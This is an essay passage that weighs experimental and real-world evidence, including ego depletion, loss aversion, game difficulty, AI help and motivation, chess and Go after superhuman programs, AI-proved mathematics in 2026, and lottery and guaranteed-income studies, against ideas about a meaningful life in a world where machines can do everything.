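Yudkowsky recalled an experiment in which people who refused a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who ate one or were never offered one. He was probably thinking of work that Roy Baumeister and colleagues published in 1998. They studied 67 students who had skipped a meal, some of whom sat in a room that smelled of fresh baking. One group had to eat radishes and resist the chocolate and cookies, another could eat the sweets, and a third skipped the food part of the experiment. All the students then tried puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution. The radish eaters gave up after about 8 minutes and the others after about 19 to 21.

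Baumeister and his colleagues concluded that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use, an effect they called ego depletion. But the researchers had told the students not to eat any cookies, so refusing them wasn't the students' own decision. The puzzles also measured how long people persisted rather than how well they could think.

Many later experiments seemed to confirm the theory, and a meta-analysis in 2010 put the average effect at about 0.6 standard deviations. An effect that size means that, about two times in three, someone who hadn't just used self-control would do better than someone who had. Other researchers then found signs of bias in this literature. For *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues had 23 laboratories run the same procedure on 2,141 people. They reported an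 effect of 0.04 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, his longtime collaborator on the theory, objected to the task the laboratories had used. Discover's *The end of ego depletion theory* accepted that earlier versions of the task had a longer record, but doubted that the two would have complained if the result had been positive. Baumeister and Vohs planned a large test of their own. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) let each of 36 laboratories use one of two procedures, with 3,531 people in all. The effect size was 0.06, and the data were four times as likely under no effect as under an effect of about the size the researchers had expected. This is strong evidence against the theory, partly because one of its defenders led the test.

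A smaller project, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), did find a small effect. Twelve laboratories gave 1,775 people a task in which the meaning of a word interferes with naming its colour, then tested how well they could stop themselves looking towards a flash. The effect was 0.10, or 0.16 after excluding people who might have answered at random. At 0.10, only about 53 times in 100 would a person who hadn't used self-control do better than one who had. Vohs and colleagues also found signs of a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue, but they hadn't set out to test this.

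So resisting a temptation for a few minutes seems to do little or nothing to people's self-control afterwards, and we should not use the cookie experiment as evidence against offering harmful options. But Yudkowsky also worried about people who could alter their brains just by asking, and would have to resist doing so for the rest of their lives. For them, the danger is giving in once. A person with a one in a thousand chance of giving in each day has about a 31% chance of doing so within a year, even if resisting never tires her.

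### Are losses twice as bad?

Yudkowsky's claim that losses weigh 2 to 2.5 times as much as gains has held up better. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average ratio of 1.96, just below his range. But estimates depend on the method. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's meta-analysis of data on risky choices put the ratio at about 1.3.

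The difference matters for a society that runs on contests. By the same arithmetic as before, a player with equal stakes must win about 66% of the time for her wins to make up for her losses at a ratio of 1.96, but only about 57% at a ratio of 1.3. Both figures are above the 50% that an average player wins.

Most of these studies infer the ratio from people's decisions. If someone turns down a coin toss that would win her $15 or lose her $10, she acts as though the loss would matter more. She may be wrong about how it would feel. In experiments that Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues published in 2006, people expected losing money to affect their feelings more than winning it would. When they actually lost, they felt less bad than they had predicted. Losses may therefore make people cautious without hurting them twice as much. (On the other hand, losing a few dollars in a laboratory is very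 different from failing an audition after ten years of practice.)

Loss aversion also doesn't show that long menus make people unhappy. Yudkowsky reasoned that someone who picks one of fourteen desserts passes up thirteen, and so suffers more losses than someone who picks one of two. But the person never had the other thirteen and may not think of them as losses. If people felt each rejected option as a loss, larger sets would have reduced satisfaction in nearly all the choice experiments, and they didn't.

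### Do people stay longer when a game is hard?

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called complete absorption in an activity flow. He thought it was most likely when a task used a person's skills fully without overwhelming her. Fong, Zaleski and Leach (2015) combined 28 studies and found that flow was moderately associated with a balance of challenge and skill. It was also associated with clear goals and a sense of control. These were mostly correlations, so enjoying a task may have made people more likely to say that it suited them.

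Experiments can avoid this problem by assigning the difficulty. Johannes Keller and Herbert Bless did this with Tetris, a game of fitting falling blocks together. Some people played a version that was too slow for them, some played one that was too fast, and others played one that adjusted its speed to the player. Those who played the adjusting version reported being more absorbed. This supports Yudkowsky's view in "High Challenge" that removing difficulty can make a game worse, at least when it leaves the player waiting for blocks to fall.

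*Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (2013), by Derek Lomas and colleagues, reports much larger experiments with a different result. The researchers varied the difficulty of an online game in which players try to hit hidden ships by judging where numbers belong on a line. They could make the game easier by enlarging the targets or allowing more time. One experiment had about 10,000 players and another about 70,000. In almost every comparison, people played longer when the game was easier. If moderate difficulty were best, they should have played longest somewhere in the middle of the range.

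The results don't refute Yudkowsky, because even the easiest version made players find the ships rather than just showing them a screen that said they had won. Players were also free to leave at any time. A hard version might drive away most people within minutes and still mean a great deal to the few who stayed. But the results are a serious problem for the view that making life harder will generally make people more involved in it.

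In the same experiments, people learned most slowly in the versions they played longest. A superintelligence that judged its games by how long people played would therefore tend to make them easy. Players might be content and still be no better at arithmetic after a year. Someone who values growth, as Yudkowsky does, would have to choose a harder version than the one people play longest, or find another way to keep them interested.

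Lomas and colleagues found in *Is Difficulty Overrated?* (2017) that novelty and suspense affected motivation separately from difficulty. A player may get bored because she has seen every level or already knows who will win. Harder arithmetic would not fix either problem, but new levels or closer contests could. This is encouraging for people who want an interesting life without much strain, although suspense still requires an outcome that could go against them.

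### A corridor that nobody takes

Yudkowsky's most distinctive claim is that a bypass spoils a challenge even for people who refuse to use it. None of the experiments on choice, willpower or loss tests this. He supported it with an imaginary game, and his readers added their experiences of real games. In *Fun Theory in EverQuest*, a player recalls choosing a character who could advance quickly without joining a group, and later regretting the missed company. But that player used the easy route, so the story doesn't show how a bypass affects people who refuse it.

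A study of boredom, *Rich Environments, Dull Experiences*, comes closer. Struk, Scholer and colleagues (2020) asked more than 200 people to sit alone and entertain themselves with their thoughts. Some sat in a nearly bare room, and others in a room with things they weren't allowed to use, such as a laptop and a puzzle. People in the second room were more bored, so an activity can seem worse beside an alternative even when nobody takes it. But these people couldn't take the alternative, whereas Yudkowsky's player can enter the corridor at any time. They were also comparing 15 minutes of sitting idle with something more interesting, while his player already has the most interesting activity available.

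A direct test would be easy to build but harder to interpret. Researchers could randomly give players a game with a visible corridor past the enemies or the same game without one, then ask how much they enjoyed it. Players who see the corridor but don't take it probably like difficulty more than average, so they might enjoy the game as much as the group without a corridor, even if seeing it spoiled some of their fun. Comparing everyone in each group would avoid this bias, but would mix the effect of seeing the corridor with the effect of using it.

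The researchers could reduce the problem by asking everyone how they like to play and comparing only people who say they would never take a shortcut. A third group could see the corridor and agree to a rule against entering it. If Suits was right about the lusory attitude, this group should enjoy the game about as much as players with no corridor. If they enjoyed it less, shared rules wouldn't be enough to protect people from a machine that could do everything for them.

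### Working with a machine, then without it

Generative AI lets researchers study help that is often better than the person's own work. *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Scientific Reports*) describes four online experiments with 3,562 participants. People did a short task, such as writing an email or a performance review, either alone or with an AI model. They then did a different task, and the researchers looked at what happened when people who had used AI had to work alone.

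People who used AI produced better work on the first task but did no better on the second, which they did alone. Working alone, they felt more in control but less motivated and more bored. The researchers later reported that, on average, motivation fell by 11% and boredom rose by 20%. People who had worked alone throughout changed little.

This matters for nearly every design that keeps difficulty, because they all require people to do something without the machine. Greta would have to do so every time she studied Japanese grammar. But she would have chosen the grammar because she wanted to learn it, while the participants were paid to do set tasks, such as writing a performance review, that few people would choose. Their boredom may also have come from the contrast with what they had just been doing. We can't tell from the experiments whether the feeling would pass in an hour or whether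 people would get used to working alone again.

The kind of help matters too. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot that would give them answers, some used a tutor version that gave hints prepared with teachers, and some had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and pupils who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

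The tutor prevented most of the harm but gave pupils no clear advantage in the exam, despite their much better practice scores. An adult had also decided that these pupils should learn mathematics. In a solved world, a pupil who wanted the answer could ask another machine, unless someone had restricted every machine or she had agreed not to ask. The study supports giving hints to people who want to learn, but it can't show how many people would still choose hints if nobody had to pass an exam.

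### From minutes to whole lives

Random assignment lets these experiments show that the longer menu or the AI caused a difference, which a player's memories of a favourite game can't do. Short experiments are also good for refuting claims about immediate effects. Ego depletion was supposed to appear within minutes, so a few minutes were enough to look for it.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about how a life would go. The boredom people feel after giving up AI might fade through hedonic adaptation, or thousands of small disappointments might add up to a dislike of working alone. An experiment that ends after half an hour gives the same result in both cases. Short experiments can also miss the rewards of difficulty, which often come late. A cello student might choose the easier exercise every day for a month if her teacher let her, but be glad ten years later that her teacher hadn't.

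Paid volunteers also have a reason to finish besides the task itself, and they go home afterwards to people who need them. A player can enjoy an easy game for twenty minutes because the rest of her day is hard enough. If she had no other difficulties, she might want more from the game, or she might find she had never wanted difficulty at all. To find out, researchers would have to change much of her life outside the game for years.

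## People whose effort is no longer needed

Nobody has run such an experiment, but machines have already overtaken people at chess, at Go and, in 2026, at solving many open problems in mathematics. Lottery prizes, pensions and guaranteed incomes have also made paid work less necessary for some people. These people don't live in a solved world, because others still need things from them and they still have human rivals, but they have lived with the change for months or years rather than half an hour.

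### Chess after the machines won

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. His successor, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to the program Deep Fritz in 2006, and the best programs have since become far stronger than any human player. Chess.com, now the largest chess site, opened in 2007. It announced its hundred-millionth account in December 2022 and a month later reported more than ten million active members in a single day.

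Some people open several accounts, and many soon stop playing. The pandemic and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* also brought in many beginners in 2020. So the figures show that unbeatable programs didn't drive people away, but not that they made chess more attractive. Most players lost little, because a club player in 1990 already had no hope of beating Kasparov.

Chess depends on players agreeing not to consult a program, which any phone can run. This is a shared rule of the kind Suits described. The international federation for correspondence chess, by contrast, lets players use programs, and as a result nearly every game at the top level is now a draw.

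When money and titles are at stake, chess organisers have to enforce the rule against computer help. They ban phones, scan players with metal detectors and delay broadcasts so that an accomplice can't send in moves. Statisticians look for players whose moves match a program's too closely. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis admitted using a phone in the toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg. In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, and later said he believed Niemann had cheated more than Niemann had admitted. Niemann had admitted cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating at the board, and nobody has proved that he did.

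Yudkowsky worried that having a way to bypass a challenge would tempt people or spoil their fun. In chess, the more serious harm seems to come from suspecting that an opponent has used an engine. Scott Alexander's fear that sport would need a surveillance state is therefore partly right about professionals, but it applies much less to friends playing at home.

Chess is good evidence that people can keep striving at something a machine does far better. It is weaker evidence that games alone could make a full life, because nearly all chess players also have jobs, families or schoolwork.

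### What Go lost and gained

Lee Sedol, who retired from Go after losing to AlphaGo, gave more than one reason for retiring. CNN (2019) quotes him as saying that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He also attributed his one win against AlphaGo to a probable bug in the program. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports him saying on television that AlphaGo had influenced his decision. According to Asia Business Daily, he said in 2024 that he had stopped enjoying the game and thought people no longer felt the awe they once had for creativity and originality.

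AlphaGo was probably not Lee Sedol's only reason for retiring. Younger players had already passed him in the rankings, and he had been in a dispute with the Korean Go association over membership fees. But his complaint was also about creativity. He had grown up thinking of a brilliant move as something a person creates, and that is hard to keep believing when a program routinely produces better ones.

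Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman Go programs appeared. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen. After such programs appeared, professionals also more often played moves that were new to the recorded games, and these new moves became associated with better play. The researchers suggest that the programs led players to break with tradition and explore.

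This counts against the fear that a superior machine makes people passive. Professionals studied with the programs and got better, as Yudkowsky would want. But a program judged the moves, so anyone who copied programs would tend to score well. A move that is new to the record may also not be the player's own idea, since she may have found it on her computer before the game. The study didn't measure whether people enjoyed playing, and its last years don't include Lee, who had stopped.

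So the findings don't contradict Lee. Go may have become richer but less rewarding for someone who wanted to be the source of its best ideas. Lee's case supports Yudkowsky's wish to keep vastly superior minds out of people's own pursuits, but most professionals kept playing, which supports Suits's view.

### Mathematicians and the open problems

Mathematics is closer than Go to the case of Vera, the doctor whose research was made unnecessary by machines, because a proof may be useful to other people and a game of Go was never meant to be.

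On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October it released results on hundreds of other problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results came with a formal version that a computer could check.

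Some of the people who had worked on these problems grieved. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, said he cried that night and woke his daughter. Jagran Josh's *‘Annihilated My Research Area’* reports that the release covered 16 questions he had worked on for years. He still had his job and his medal, so a loss of money or status doesn't explain his distress.

Jake Boggan's case is even clearer because mathematics wasn't his career. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, he wrote that he had spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a problem about graphs, and had enjoyed it. Hearing that a machine had apparently proved it made him sad "in a far-off way", as if a former girlfriend had died. If he had only wanted the struggle, he could have left the proof unread and kept working, like Suits's William Seeker. Apparently he also wanted the question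 to be open. Mathematicians have always run the risk that a human rival would solve their problem first, but not that hundreds of problems would be solved in one night.

Younger mathematicians who lose a problem can also lose a career. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said the release had wiped out the whole research programmes of many people just starting out. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Survey* describes an MIT survey of 268 early-career mathematicians, mostly graduate students. About 70% thought they were less likely to continue in mathematics than they had been in mid-July, and 9% thought they were more likely to. Worried students may have been more likely to respond. The survey also asked about careers, so it doesn't measure how many would still do mathematics in a solved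 world, where they wouldn't need a university post to live on.

### Is a proof worth having if nobody understands it?

Many mathematicians replied that solving problems had never been the main purpose of their work. Twenty-five Fields medallists said so in an open letter in September, calling problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*). James Maynard, who signed the letter, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

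Terence Tao had worked out this position in August, before either announcement, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026). He asked his colleagues to suppose that machines would soon do a good share of research, and to say what they wanted from research. The goals he listed include solving problems, understanding the world, training students and making things of lasting beauty. In the past, progress on one usually brought progress on the others, so mathematicians could pursue solutions and get the rest along the way. A machine that produces only solutions breaks that connection. Tao also divided the work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory. He thought the last stage was the slowest and the most valuable.

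If human understanding is part of the goal, a machine can help but can't reach the goal by itself. Tao worried that a polished AI proof may be easy to read but hard to learn from. When people write up a proof, they leave traces of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers in great frustration, but he later sought them out.

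This is a good practical reason to keep some difficulty, but a better machine could remove that reason by marking the hard steps or setting each reader exercises, much as the tutor in the Turkish schools gave hints. Tao expected AI to get better at explaining. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026), by a professor with 45 years in the field, argues that mathematics is about understanding why proofs work and extending them to new contexts. That gives mathematicians plenty to do while AI proofs are badly written. Once the proofs are written well, mathematicians could still want to understand them, but nobody else would need mathematicians to explain them.

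The gap between proof and understanding soon widened. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that many considered the most important open problem in mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the computer-checked version had passed several independent tests, while an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, objected that the proof didn't answer the question "why?" at all. Even Alpöge, who thought something greater was beginning, spoke of losing "a principal guiding light".

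Some mathematicians were optimistic. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, found the responses on mathematicians' blogs generally positive, though his post appeared the day before OpenAI's large release. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, expected too few people to fill all the necessary jobs, in mathematics or elsewhere. He may be right about the next few years, but no such jobs would remain in a solved world.

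According to Monitor.hr's *Samo da se ne preračuna*, a Croatian summary of the debate, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto went further. He argued that people should be delighted if a proof costs no more than a good dinner, and that what matters is whether they understand it, not where it came from. Yudkowsky said something similar about a cure for cancer, but a patient needs the cure, while few people needed Barnette's conjecture settled this year. Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of *Quanta*, says in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) that mathematicians often pose problems because they make interesting journeys, and that AI models "just skip to the end".

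Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, points out that most frontier problems remain unsolved even after massive computation, and that the supply of problems is infinite. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* is less hopeful about new problems, because good conjectures have usually come from people struggling with earlier ones. If machines end that struggle early, people may stop producing new questions worth asking. Tao's point supports Yudkowsky on novelty, but even with an infinite supply of problems, people will have nothing to add if machines are always ahead of them.

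Some mathematicians have tried to keep AI away from their work. The Week reports that researchers have stopped listing open questions at the end of their papers so that bots can't collect them. The roughly 750 members of the Association for Human Mathematics pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. An independent advisory group that OpenAI had consulted also said that AI companies shouldn't test advanced problems on their internal models, according to The Indian Express, but OpenAI published its results anyway.

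Mathematicians who want to be the first to prove a theorem have a harder time protecting their challenge than chess players do. Two chess players can agree not to use a program, and their game is safe whatever anyone else does. But once anyone publishes a proof, the problem is solved for everyone. A community that wants to discover things first therefore can't protect itself by its own rules, and would need power over outsiders. This is a serious difficulty for the Archipelago and for Nozick's framework, though it doesn't affect communities that only want to understand or to play.

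### Life without a job

People who lose their jobs usually lose several things at once, so we can't tell from their unhappiness which loss caused it. Some studies change one or two of these things and leave the others much the same.

| Change | Income | Status | Structure of the day | Being needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning a lottery prize | Rises | Little change | The winner decides | She can keep her job |
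| Going from unemployment to a pension | Much the same | Recovers | Little change | No employer needed her before or after |
| Getting paid work instead of the same sum in cash | The same | May rise | Improves | Somebody wants the work done |
| Receiving a guaranteed income | Rises | Little change | The recipient decides | She can keep her job |

Lottery prizes are useful evidence because winning is random. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won little or nothing, and the difference did not appear to fade after more than a decade. The difference was small, about 0.04 standard deviations for each $100,000, and the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health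 were smaller still. So hedonic adaptation doesn't erase every gain, though much of this gain seems to have been satisfaction with money.

Most lottery winners kept working. Cesarini, Lindqvist and two colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize, mostly because they worked shorter hours. Someone who won $100,000 would earn roughly $1,000 less a year. The sociologists Bengt Furåker and Anna Hedenus surveyed 420 Swedish winners and found that about 62% had carried on working exactly as before, while 12% had quit their jobs.

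These lottery results are evidence against the idea that people will stop trying as soon as they can afford to, which Yudkowsky raised with the example of the children of the very rich. But many of the prizes were too small to live on. Also, a nurse who wins the lottery may keep working because her patients still need her, a reason that would disappear in a solved world.

### Retiring from unemployment

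In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a German survey that interviews the same households every year to study how life satisfaction changes at retirement. Unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, but became substantially more satisfied when they retired, even though their days hardly changed. Higher incomes didn't explain the improvement. People who retired from a job showed no such rise on average.

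The researchers' explanation is that a person of working age thinks she ought to support herself, and a pensioner doesn't. If so, much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet a norm that retirement cancels. This helps Bostrom, who doubts that a life of leisure has to feel like failure. In a solved world nobody would have a job, and the norm might disappear. (It might not disappear quickly. People who grew up proud of their work could go on judging themselves by it for years.)

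An earlier German study by Knabe, Schöb and others (2010), *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, supports part of this. When researchers asked people how they had felt hour by hour, the unemployed had enjoyed their day about as much as people with jobs, who spent much of theirs on work they didn't much like. The unemployed were still less satisfied with their lives as a whole. Someone who thinks only feelings matter could conclude that the unemployed were missing little, but Yudkowsky would disagree because he thinks other things matter too.

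Neither study measures the harm of no longer being useful. A man who moves from unemployment to a pension is no more useful to an employer than before, and he may be useful to his grandchildren in both periods. Pensioners also tend to believe that they have earned their rest, which nobody born into a solved world could believe.

### The same money, with and without work

When the textile mill at Marienthal in Austria closed around 1930, almost the whole village lost its work. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that the villagers borrowed only about half as many library books as before, despite having far more free time, and that men could hardly say how they had spent the day. This seems to count against any utopia of leisure, though the villagers were also very poor, and poverty alone might have made them listless.

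*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam et al., 2022) reports an experiment in the Rohingya refugee camps of Bangladesh. It randomly assigned 745 refugees to receive simple paid work, the same amount of money without work, or neither. Work improved people's psychological well-being substantially more than cash alone did. Afterwards, 66% of those who had worked were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

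This is the best evidence here that people want something from work besides money. It supports Yudkowsky, who wanted to replace bad work with better work instead of abolishing it, and counts against the view that comfort is enough. It doesn't show that people must be needed. The job also gave the refugees a timetable and a reason to go out, and a football league or a choir might have done the same, as Danaher would expect. They also had very little else to do, unlike people in a solved world.

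### Three years of guaranteed income

OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. It gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment made people about 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force and reduced their work by about 1.3 hours a week. In a later version of the paper, the estimated fall in participation is nearly 4 points. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. On average they didn't move into better jobs, and the researchers found no clear overall increase in education, though younger recipients may have studied more.

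This result gives little support to the hope that people freed from toil will take up study. But an hour or so a week is not much free time, and people on low incomes may have needed rest more than study. In a companion paper, Sarah Miller and colleagues reported that stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but that the improvement was gone by the second. That looks more like hedonic adaptation than the Swedish results do, though prices were rising fast in those years, and a monthly payment that will soon stop is different from a large sum in the bank.

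Results were better in a German trial, in which researchers at DIW Berlin and their partners followed 122 people who lived alone and received €1,200 a month from June 2021 to May 2024. The recipients became more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group, felt more in control of them, and went on working about 40 hours a week. This supports giving people the means to live and letting them decide how hard to make their lives, since most recipients kept their jobs. But they knew the payments would end after three years, so they had good reason to keep working whether or not their jobs gave them a purpose.
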